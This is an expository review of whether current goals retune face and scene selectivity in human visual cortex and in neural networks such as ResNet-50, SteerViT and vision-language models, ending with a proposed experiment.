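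Kay and Yeatman's later findings suggest another explanation. Someone searching for people may have to look harder at a dog than at a bridge before rejecting it, and someone searching for vehicles may hesitate over a large machine. If harder images get a larger multiplier, tuning will appear to shift towards things that resemble the target. Rescaling each voxel doesn't remove this effect, because the multiplier differs from one image to the next. Attention may also have moved across the screen. The conference abstract *Selective attention warps the representation of space throughout cortical visual networks* reports that searching for either target shifted the coding of space towards the edge of the visual field in most of the networks studied.

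Participants in this experiment also searched for members of a category, so the category and behavioural readings predict similar shifts. A search for anything one could sit on would separate them better, because chairs, low walls and tree stumps belong to different categories. If voxels shifted towards all of these, and away from tall walls and standing trees, the shift would follow what people could do with an object rather than what kind of object it was.

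### Knowing the goal before the picture appears

Recordings from single neurons avoid the problem of mixed voxels. Some people with severe epilepsy have electrodes in their brains so that doctors can find where their seizures start. *Verbally specified task goals reorganize visual codes in human ventral temporal cortex* (Kim, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 773 neurons in six brain areas of 11 such patients, including 164 in ventral temporal cortex.

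On each trial, a patient saw two pictures from the same category (cars, animals, fruits or human faces), one after the other, and chose one according to a rule such as "Choose the younger face". The rule came either before or after the first picture. Every picture appeared in both conditions, so the researchers could compare responses to the first picture when the patient knew the goal and when the patient didn't. The two conditions were similarly difficult overall. Patients chose correctly on 76% of trials when the rule came first and 74% when it came later, and the average reaction time was 1.29 seconds in both.

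A simple classifier identified the first picture's category from activity in ventral temporal cortex 64.6% of the time when the rule had come first and 52.1% when it hadn't, compared with 25% for guessing. Of the 164 neurons, 69 distinguished between categories, and 17 of these also responded differently depending on when the rule came. Some of the 17 responded more strongly to their preferred category when the rule came first, and others less strongly. Another eight neurons showed only the effect of timing.

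The clearer separation fits easily with a category view, in which the brain already had a code for cars, animals, fruits and faces, and that code became easier to read when people knew their task. Kim and colleagues suggest that feedback may amplify the relevant neurons while leaving their category tuning intact. The experiment compared a known goal with an unknown one, but testing for retuning would require comparing two known goals, such as judging the age of a face and judging its expression.

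Many of the rules also named the category, so a patient who had just read "Choose the more colorful car" knew that a car was coming. Some category-selective neurons became active during the instruction when it mentioned their preferred category, and that activity might have carried over to the picture and helped the classifier. For the second picture, accuracy was 69.8% if the rule had come immediately before it and 59.1% if the rule had come before the first picture, even though the patients always knew both the rule and the category by then. A recent reminder may therefore matter more than having a goal. A simple check would be to compare only rules that name no category, such as "Select the image with fewer objects".

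The size of the effect is also uncertain. When the researchers compared all six brain areas, using 74 neurons from each and correcting for multiple comparisons, the difference between early and late rules in ventral temporal cortex was no longer significant for either picture. This test is stricter and uses less data, so it doesn't show that the effect is absent, but it makes the difference between 64.6% and 52.1% look less secure. The researchers also chose each neuron's preferred category from the trials where the rule came first, which tends to exaggerate the response on those trials. The paper reports no control of where patients looked.

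Kim and colleagues trace the effect to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area in the middle of the frontal lobe that helps control behaviour. They found that the timing of spikes in ventral temporal cortex was linked to rhythms in this area. On trials where the rule came later, the link was stronger when patients chose correctly. The account of the mechanism is hard to assess because the paper's results section describes the link as stronger when the rule came first, while its discussion describes an increase when the rule came later.

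Nigam and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory neural codes in the human temporal cortex flexibly adjust representational geometry*, came closer to comparing several known goals. They recorded brain activity in patients who learned to tell individual items apart, sort them into categories and form abstract concepts, using similar pictures for all three tasks. In the temporal cortex, the distances between responses to different pictures changed to suit the task. If two pictures belong to the same category, for instance, similar responses help with sorting them, while different responses help with telling them apart.

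That is better evidence for the relevance view than a general increase in accuracy would be. But the conference abstract gives no numbers, and the pictures were similar rather than identical. The patients were also still learning the tasks, so some of the change could be a lasting effect of practice. Having patients switch repeatedly between tasks they already knew well, using the same pictures, would show how much of the change depended on the current goal.

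### From watching films to driving through a city

The experiments described so far used goals that people could pursue while lying still and pressing a button. Zhang and Gallant (2026), in *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks*, compared two much more natural activities. Five people had watched films in a scanner. Six others had acted as taxi drivers, using a steering wheel and pedals to find their way through a virtual city full of cars and pedestrians. The researchers estimated weights in each small patch of cortex for 11 categories that occurred in both experiments, such as people, vehicles, buildings and traffic signs. They correlated the weights from driving with those from watching. A correlation of 1 would mean the same tuning, 0 unrelated tuning and −1 opposite tuning.

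The correlation was significantly below 1 in 42% of the cortex, on average. The shifts were strongest in the parahippocampal place area and two other scene regions, followed by regions that control visual attention. They were weakest in the fusiform face area, the extrastriate body area and a region involved in thinking about other people's beliefs, where they were similar to those in the first stage of visual cortex. Vehicles changed most, and their pattern across the brain resembled that of inanimate things when people watched films and that of animate things when people drove. The virtual cars had no visible drivers, so people inside the cars can't explain this change.

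At first sight, this supports the relevance view for places but limits it for faces. A region that helps with navigation changed considerably when people had to navigate, while the face and body regions changed less. If selectivity throughout this cortex depended strongly on the current goal, the face area should have changed more than early visual cortex did.

The direction of the shifts fits Ritchie and colleagues' account less well than the size does. In their jogger example, a person's gaze becomes useful for navigation, and patches that serve navigation might begin to represent it. Other road users matter to a driver in a similar way. Yet most regions of the brain's navigation network, including its scene-selective parts, shifted towards things like pavements, buildings and fields and away from vehicles and people. Areas elsewhere, including parts of the frontal lobe, shifted towards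 vehicles. This looks more like one set of regions handling the route and another handling the traffic. Ritchie and colleagues allow for that possibility, but the category reading would also predict it.

However, the comparison is a weak test of goals because the two experiments differed in other ways. The film watchers kept their eyes on one spot, while the drivers looked wherever they liked. The two groups were different people and saw different images. People labelled the films by hand, whereas the game's software labelled whatever was near the driver's gaze. Any of these differences could lower the correlation. The significance test doesn't rule them out, because its baseline came from refitting resampled versions of the film data. It shows only that the two experiments gave different results.

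Zhang and Gallant call the study exploratory for these reasons. They checked whether categories that were more common in one experiment had shifted more, and found no significant relationship. But with only 11 categories, a correlation would normally have to reach about 0.6 to be significant, so they could have missed a moderate effect. They also argue that gain can't explain the shifts. That argument would be convincing if the same people had seen the same images, but here differences in gaze or images could have changed the estimated tuning even if the goal had no effect.

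The face area's apparent stability may also partly reflect how it was measured. Only one of the 11 categories was people. Suppose a patch has a weight of 5 for people, 0.5 for five other categories and −0.5 for the remaining five. If driving reversed the sign of all ten small weights but left the large one unchanged, the correlation between the two sets would still be about 0.8. A single large weight would not keep the correlation high in the place area, because roads, buildings, fields and several other categories are all parts of scenes. The correlation also ignores overall strength, so the face area could have responded half as strongly to everything during driving and shown no shift.

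*Task-modulated neural responses in scene-selective regions of the human brain* (2025) gives some independent evidence that goals affect the scene regions, using a smaller change of goal with the same pictures. In the study, 21 people looked at indoor scenes such as restrooms and seating areas, and either categorised them or decided whether to approach or avoid them. A model based on the task explained activity patterns in scene-selective regions better than the other models tested. The task also affected how well a program could decode a scene's category, although decoding from one of the regions, the occipital place area, worked during both tasks. Because a region can carry a general signal about the task without changing which scenes it prefers, these results are stronger evidence that goals affect activity in the scene regions than that they change the regions' preferences.

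These experiments show no comparable result for the face area. Driving may have been a poor way to look for one, since the drivers had little reason to study anyone's face. A better test would have the same people watch short clips of a pedestrian at the kerb twice, keeping their eyes fixed on the pedestrian's face. They would judge once whether the pedestrian has seen the car and will wait, and once whether the pedestrian looks friendly. The clips would be chosen to make the two judgements equally hard. If the place area responded to the pedestrian's gaze direction only during the first judgement, or the face area responded most strongly to different faces during each, effort and eye movements could not easily explain the difference.

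## Whether goals can change selectivity in a network

Because a picture is the only input to ResNet-50, the response r of any unit depends on nothing but the picture x:

r = f(x)

The current goal doesn't appear in this equation, so the units' preferences can't change when the goal does. That they stay constant is therefore no evidence for the category reading. A unit that responded to curves, or to the brightness of the top left corner, would be just as constant. The same is true of the networks that Dobs and colleagues and Prince and colleagues trained.

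A goal can still enter a network at three points. Training for a different purpose changes f, although f then stays the same from one picture to the next. The readout can use the same activations differently depending on the goal. Or the network can take the goal g as a second input:

r = f(x, g)

Goal modulation requires this second input, and the input has to reach the units before they respond.

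### Answers that change while the units don't

A flexible readout is easy to mistake for goal modulation, because either can make a network's answers depend on the goal. Suppose a kitchen photograph produces an activation of 3 in a face unit and 2 in a kettle unit. A readout that uses the face unit to answer "Is anyone there?" and the kettle unit to answer "Is there a kettle?" will get both answers right without changing either activation.

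A test by Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, shows how well a readout can perform. They took 100 photographs of each of six kinds of place and edited five objects into them, one at a time, such as a fruit bowl into kitchens. A network then had to match two kitchens with fruit bowls when most of the alternatives were kitchens containing something else. DINOv2, an image encoder trained only on images, succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

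CLIP and a similar encoder, SigLIP, were also trained on text, but they process pictures and text separately. Adding the object's name to their output made almost no difference, and adding the wrong name did no harm. FLAIR, a network that uses the text to select positions in a fixed encoder's output, did much better, at 81.3%. The encoder's units respond exactly as they would without the text, so a goal can greatly change a network's output without any goal modulation in its encoder.

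The same caution applies to studies of how networks label faces. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) tests whether models label a face-like object "Human", and how this depends on the words that define the categories. If new wording changed the label, the face units might still have responded as before, because the change could have arisen at any stage between the image and the label.

### Goals built in by training

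Lu and Wang's comparison of two ResNets shows how much a new training task can change the units. The language codes that their second ResNet learned to produce came from captions. One program wrote a caption for every ImageNet photograph, another turned each caption into 768 numbers, and the training reduced a weighted sum of two errors:

loss = classification error + 100 × squared error on the caption's numbers

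The factor of 100 keeps the two parts similar in size. The extra task left the network's ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged at 76.1%, but the share of selective units in the late layer rose for faces and the other three categories.

| Preferred category | Original ResNet | After training with captions |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.01% | 7.01% |
| Bodies | 1.27% | 5.34% |
| Places | 0.80% | 3.09% |
| Words | 1.23% | 6.32% |

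One explanation is that captions made these categories relevant to the network's task. The class label for a photograph may be "seat belt", while its caption probably mentions the woman wearing it. If selectivity reflects lasting relevance, a network that has to describe people should develop more units selective for them. But this explanation doesn't obviously predict that the units' preferences would also weaken on average, as they did. Some of the difference could also come from training for longer than the original ResNet. A useful control would be to train the original ResNet for the same additional time on captions shuffled between photographs.

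Training on the language task has a lasting effect on the network, but it does not give the network a goal that can change from one picture to the next. The trained network produces both a class and a caption code for every picture, and nobody can set it to prioritize only one of them.

Training on a task related to behaviour doesn't always produce the organisation found in the brain. In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025) scanned 18 people while they looked at faces, headless bodies, hands, tools, other graspable objects, and objects too large to pick up. In the left lateral part of occipitotemporal cortex, the overlap between the hand and tool patches covered 45% of the smaller patch. The hand patch didn't overlap with the patch for other graspable objects, such as glasses. The researchers think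 this is because people use both hands and tools to act on other things, whereas a glass is usually something they act on.

They looked for the same pattern in a network whose units lie on a simulated sheet of cortex, and they trained the network five times from different starting points. Faces, bodies and hands tended to share units, and so did the three kinds of object. But hands shared units with tools no more than with other graspable objects. Both pairs scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means the two always occur together.

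Cortinovis and colleagues also compared two ordinary ResNet-50s, one trained to name objects and the other to name actions in short videos. If action organised the activations, things that people use to act on other things should have evoked similar patterns. Neither network showed this significantly in any layer. *Action-Related Organization of Object Representations in Human Visual Cortex and Topographic Models*, Cortinovis's doctoral thesis, brings together several such studies. Its topographic models reproduce much of the organisation of ventral cortex but consistently miss the action-related organisation of lateral cortex.

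This gap gives the behavioural reading some support, because one obvious difference between people and these networks is that people act on objects. Learning to name actions is a poor substitute for performing them. Cortinovis and colleagues point out that the label "opening" covers both opening a box and opening one's eyes, so a network can learn the label without learning how a hand opens a box. They suggest training simulated agents that have to grasp and use objects.

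However, they also offer an explanation that doesn't involve action, which is that the brain may put hands and tools close together because they often appear together. Training a network on video from cameras worn by carpenters and cooks would help separate the two explanations, because the network would be shown hands using tools but would never use one itself. The people in the scanner only watched for repeated pictures, so the overlap of hands and tools is evidence about lasting relevance and doesn't show what would happen if someone urgently needed a tool.

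### Multiplying by a goal

Researchers first gave convolutional networks a current goal by borrowing an idea from the psychology of attention. Lindsay and Miller did this in 2018, and Luo, Roads and Love (2020), in *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed a simpler version. They took VGG-16, an image classifier, and inserted a set of 512 weights partway through it, one for each filter in the layer before:

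response of filter k under goal g = w_k(g) × r_k(x)

For each goal, such as finding cats, the researchers trained a separate set of weights and left the rest of the network unchanged. The weights all started at 1 and couldn't become negative. Bickford Smith, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding top-down attention using task-oriented ablation design*, used a similar mechanism and stressed that the weights depend only on the task, so they are the same for every picture and every position within it.

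This multiplication can have a large effect. Luo and colleagues tested VGG-16 on a blotchy photograph in which most people can't see the dalmatian until someone tells them it is there. The network's top prediction was "shower curtain", with a probability of 5%. With the attention weights for dalmatians applied, its top prediction was "dalmatian", with a probability of 55%. Across ordinary photographs, blends of two photographs and photographs chosen to fool networks, stronger attention produced more correct detections but also more false alarms. At moderate strength, the gain in correct detections outweighed the increase in false alarms, and d′ increased.

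These models can't show whether a goal changes the gain of the filters it acts on or retunes them, because the researchers built in a gain change. Multiplying a filter's responses by a weight leaves its selectivity index the same under every goal, unless the weight is zero and the filter stops responding.

Later layers are less constrained. Suppose a unit in a later layer adds the responses of two filters. The first responds at 4 to a face and 0 to a doorway, and the second at 1 to the face and 3 to the doorway. The unit responds at 5 to the face and 3 to the doorway, so a localizer would classify it as a face unit. If a goal doubles the second filter's responses, the unit responds at 6 to both. If the goal triples them, the unit responds at 7 to the face and 9 to the doorway, so it now prefers doorways. A goal can therefore retune a unit in one layer by changing only the gain of a filter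 in the layer before.

Ruthardt and colleagues built a more flexible network, SteerViT, by feeding text into DINOv2 itself. They added small modules to every other layer, in which each position in the picture draws on the words of the text. In simplified form:

new activation = old activation + tanh(α) × c(x, g)

Here c(x, g) is what the module draws from the text, given what is at that position, and α controls how much of it enters. At the start of training α is 0, so the network behaves exactly like DINOv2. The researchers then trained only the added parts, by giving the network a phrase and having it find the region of the picture that the phrase describes. The design permits retuning because c depends on the picture as well as the text, so the same instruction can raise a unit's response to a kettle and lower its response to a face.

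SteerViT found the matching object 96.0% of the time, and its accuracy fell by 48.3 percentage points when the text named the wrong object. The text alone can't have supplied the answer, since every picture in a comparison came with the same text. These results are good evidence that a written goal can change what an image encoder represents about a picture.

This result is weaker evidence about the preferences of units, because the measurement used a summary of the whole picture, and the text affects which positions contribute to that summary. When Ruthardt and colleagues joined four photographs into one image and named something in it, the network's attention moved towards the named thing. A summary drawn mostly from the fruit bowl would differ from one drawn mostly from the kitchen even if every unit kept the same preferences, much as a person's retinal image changes when they move their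 eyes.

### Putting the question before the picture

The most informative published experiment on goals uses vision-language models, networks that take an image and text together and answer in text. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, studied two of them, Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL3. Both process a picture and a question in roughly this way:

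1. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of activation patterns, each for a small patch. It receives no text.
2. The model places these patterns in a sequence with the words, as if each patch were another word.
3. In each layer of the language model, every position in the sequence draws on the positions before it, but not on those after it.

Because of the last step, the order of the image and the question matters. If the image comes first, the activations at its patches are identical whether the question is about faces or doorways. The question can affect only the later positions, where the model computes its answer. If the question comes first, it can change the activations at the patches, so Song and colleagues put the text before the image.

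Any change in selectivity must have arisen in the language model, because the image encoder processed the image without the text. Even if the model answers questions well, the selectivity of a face unit in this kind of encoder is as fixed as in ResNet-50.

The main pictures showed two or three simple shapes, such as a red heart and a green triangle, with no colour or shape repeated within a picture. In response to a text question, the model had to count the objects with some property, say whether any object had it, or name the object in a certain place, such as above the green square. For each kind of question and each layer, Song and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 pictures to tell from an object's patches whether the question was about that object.

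In the early layers, the classifiers did no better than chance. Their accuracy rose through the network and peaked in the middle to late layers. When the researchers removed the question, or replaced it with a description of all the objects or of objects that weren't there, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer.

Describing all the objects is an imperfect control for mentioning one of them. "How many shapes are red?" mentions only red, so the patches of a red heart might change because of the word rather than the task. The questions about position are more convincing. "What shapes are above the green square?" mentions only the square, and the classifier had to separate the object above it from another object that the text didn't mention either. To mark the right one, the model has to determine which object the question refers to.

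### A mark for whatever matters

The classifiers show that the model's activations contain information about an object's relevance, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Song and colleagues ran the same picture with two different questions and subtracted an object's activations when it was irrelevant from its activations when it was relevant. They averaged this difference over many pictures to get a direction, which they could add to an object's patches to make the object count as relevant or subtract to make it count as irrelevant.

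If the question is how many green shapes there are and the picture contains one, adding the direction to a blue cross can make the model answer "2". On 1,000 questions of each kind that Qwen had originally answered correctly, such changes succeeded about 60% of the time for counting and nearly always for the other two kinds. Random directions of the same length consistently did worse. Directions computed from one kind of question mostly worked for the others too, but the one from position questions worked poorly for counting. Directions computed from coloured shapes also worked on 100 ordinary photographs. For example, when the model was asked to name the objects to the left of a bottle, moving the direction to a wine glass elsewhere in the photograph made it name the glass instead.

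These models seem to add a fairly general signal to the activations of whatever object the question is about. This is goal modulation by any reasonable definition, because the current goal changes the response to an unchanged image. But it doesn't fit neatly into either of the two forms that matter for the dispute about the brain.

A researcher could easily mistake this for retuning. Suppose a unit's response is 2 to a face and 3 to a doorway, and the mark adds 2 to whichever the question is about. When the question is about the face, the responses are 4 to the face and 3 to the doorway. When it is about the doorway, they are 2 and 5. The unit's underlying preference is the same in both cases, but the added mark makes it appear to switch from preferring faces to preferring doorways.

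### Shape and colour

Song and colleagues also looked for changes in how the models represent an object's properties. They averaged the activations for all red objects, without any text, and subtracted the average for all objects to get a direction for red. They did the same for the other colours and shapes. An object's score on a direction measures how strongly its patches represent that property.

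Compared with a text that only described the picture, telling the model to focus on shape raised objects' scores for their own shape, and telling it to focus on colour did the same for colour. The effect also occurred when the text didn't mention the property. When two objects overlapped, asking the model to describe either the front or the back one raised the scores for that object's colour and shape. Scores for colours and shapes that weren't in the picture hardly changed.

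In the questions about position, this strengthening appeared several layers after the mark. Song and colleagues suggest that the model first identifies the relevant object and then sharpens its properties. The order is some evidence for this, but it doesn't show that the mark causes the sharpening. A direct test would be to remove the mark from the middle layers and check whether the later sharpening disappears.

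Most of this looks more like a gain change along certain directions than like retuning. Suppose a circle scores 3 for "circle" and −0.6 for each of the other five shapes, so the six scores average zero. Multiplying shape information by 1.5 raises the score for the correct shape to 4.5 and lowers the others to −0.9. Song and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the shape instruction with the colour instruction. They interpreted the fall as active suppression, but a simple increase in gain would also produce it.

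Another of their analyses supports the same conclusion. They showed Qwen 36 pictures of single objects, one for each combination of six colours and six shapes, and measured how similar the activations were for each pair of pictures. Activations for objects of the same colour were more similar when the question was about colour than when it was about shape. But even when the question was about colour, shape explained the similarities better than colour did.

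To test whether the late changes affect the answer, the researchers froze the relevant object's activations from a given layer onwards while the rest of the model ran as usual. They measured how strongly the model favoured the correct colour or shape over the other object's. Freezing reduced this preference whichever layer it started from, even the final ones.

The freezing test stops everything that would have happened at those patches, so it can't show that the strengthening of colour or shape is what matters. In a more specific experiment, the researchers added or subtracted the direction for a property. This changed the model's confidence much more when done at the relevant object than at the other one, especially in late layers. Together, the two experiments make it likely that the model uses the strengthened properties, though they measured confidence rather than mistakes.

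The study covers colours, shapes and relevance in pictures of a few flat objects, and its tests with photographs covered only the mark. Song and colleagues didn't run a localizer or look at units with labels such as "face" or "scene". Their results show that a current goal can change a network's internal response to an image, but not that it can change what a face unit responds to most.

### Studies that come close

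As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have changed a network's goal and measured its face or scene units. Several studies include some of what such an experiment would need.

In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) gave two vision-language models the same images with different instructions. The tasks were answering questions, reading text in the image, writing captions and matching images to text. For each task, they found the units that contributed most to the correct output, then silenced them to see how much performance fell. Some units mattered for several tasks and others for only one. But a unit can respond the same way in every task and still matter for only one, if only that task's readout uses it. The researchers also recorded the units at the last position before the answer, where the model has already combined the image with the instruction, rather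 than at the image patches.

Oota, Pahwa and colleagues (2025), in *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs*, gave models the same film clips with 13 instructions, such as describing the place or the characters' emotions. They used the resulting activations to predict the brain activity of four people who had watched the films, including activity in face and scene areas. Activations from different instructions best matched different parts of the brain. However, the activations came from the words the models produced, so they partly reflect how a description of a place differs from a description of a feeling. The goal also varied only in the models, because the four people had simply watched the films.

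AlKhamissi and colleagues provide the best starting point because they ran a human localizer on a vision-language model and suppressed the units it identified. However, they never varied the goal, and their face units were in the image encoder, which the text can't affect. When they searched beyond the encoder, they also found selective units in the language part of the model. If the text comes before the image, those units could respond differently to the same picture under different goals.

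### A proposed test

The following experiment is a proposal that no one has carried out. It combines the localizer with Song and colleagues' method of putting text before a fixed image.

1. **Find the units under neutral text.** Put a sentence such as "Here is a picture" before each localizer image and look for face and scene units at the patches, in several layers of the language model. Confirm their preferences on new images and with a second localizer. Then keep the same units throughout, because choosing new ones under each goal would hide any change in the old ones.
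2. **Vary the goal and keep the photographs.** Use street photographs that contain a doorway and a person who either faces the camera or has turned away. One text asks roughly how old the person is, another where the person will walk next, and a third what the pavement is made of. All three questions have an answer for every photograph.
3. **Control for mere mention.** Neither question about the person should contain "face", "back" or "doorway". Further texts should name these things without making them useful, as in "Faces show a person's age. What is the pavement made of?" All texts should have the same length, so that the picture always starts at the same place in the sequence.
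4. **Compare the responses.** For each unit, test whether a gain and an offset can turn its responses under neutral text into its responses under each goal.
5. **Suppress the units under each goal.** Measure what this does to the answers, and compare it with suppressing equally many random units with similar average activations.

Two further checks take little extra work. Changing the goal must not change the responses of the image encoder's units, and if it does, there is a mistake in the procedure. The same is true of responses at the image patches when the text comes after the image. Putting the text second also shows whether the model needs goal modulation, since it may answer just as well when only the readout depends on the goal.

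Suppose that under neutral text, a face unit responds at 10 to a face, 4 to a person's back and 1 to a doorway. The new goal is to predict where the person will walk next. A back is about as useful for this as a face, and a doorway is somewhat useful because people walk through them. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Face | Back | Doorway | Index for face against back | Correlation with neutral responses |
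|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Gain change | 8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Retuning | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0.76 |

In the gain change, the goal multiplies every response by 0.8, so the unit still prefers faces by the same proportion. In the retuning, the unit loses its preference for faces and no longer distinguishes a face from a back, despite a correlation of 0.76.

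The fit makes the difference clearer:

response under the goal = a × response under neutral text + b

For the gain change, a is 0.8, b is 0 and the fit is perfect. For the retuning, the best fit has a at about 0.38 and b at about 3.76. It predicts responses of 7.6, 5.3 and 4.1 instead of 7, 7 and 3, and leaves 43% of the variance unexplained. The offset b matters because a goal could add the same amount to every response. That would change the selectivity index but not the order of the images, so it wouldn't count as retuning.

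Three images are far too few for a real test, which would need hundreds. A network has no scanner noise, but even a trivial change of wording will make the correlation slightly less than 1. The test should therefore include about ten wordings of each goal, to show how much variation comes from wording alone. A correlation of 0.76 between goals would be strong evidence that the goal matters if wordings of the same goal correlate at 0.99, but very weak evidence if they correlate at 0.8.

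The general mark that Song and colleagues found requires one more term:

response under the goal = a × response under neutral text + b + c × m

Here m is 1 if the goal makes that part of the picture relevant and 0 if it doesn't. A real mark should add about the same amount, c, to the unit's response whether the relevant thing is a dog, a puddle, a bicycle or a back. If this equation accounts for the responses, the unit has kept its preference and also carries the mark. Retuning would leave differences that neither the gain nor the mark explains. The same equation should be fitted to face and scene directions as well as to units.

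### What each reading predicts

The readings differ both in how the face units should respond to the new goal and in what suppressing those units should do.

| Reading | Responses when the goal is to predict where someone will walk | Effect of suppressing the face units |
|---|---|---|
| Category | No change, or a gain change such as 8, 3.2 and 0.8 | Worse judgements from faces under any goal, but not from backs |
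| Lasting relevance only | No change, or a gain change | Worse performance at whatever training made the units useful for, under any goal |
| Lasting relevance and current goal | Retuning such as 7, 7 and 3 | Worse predictions of movement from backs, with much less effect on judging age from backs |
| General features | Any change follows the features that the goal strengthens, even in irrelevant objects | Worse performance at any task that needs those features, including tasks with objects |

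The responses in this test alone can't show whether the preferences reflect category or lasting relevance, because the preferences could stay fixed in either case. Separating the two explanations would require varying the training, as Lu and Wang did.

A picture of a coat on a hook could separate current relevance from general features, because the coat has much the same outline as a person's back but cannot walk. If the goal strengthens the response to that outline, the response to the coat should rise too. If the units respond to what helps predict movement, only the response to the back should rise. The test requires the model to recognise the coat correctly, which is easy to check by prompting it to name the object.

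Suppressing the units removes their ordinary response together with any change due to the goal, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the change. A more precise test would replace the units' activations with those from the same photograph under neutral text. In the retuned unit, the response to the back would return from 7 to 4. If the model then became worse at predicting where people would walk, the retuning itself would have contributed to the answer.

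A negative result would be harder to interpret. If the units didn't retune, and the model answered equally well whether the text came before or after the picture, retuning may have been unnecessary, because the readout can retrieve the relevant information from the patches after the question is processed. Constant preferences would be stronger evidence for the category reading if the model answered clearly better with the text first, and still did so after the researchers restored the face units' neutral activations.
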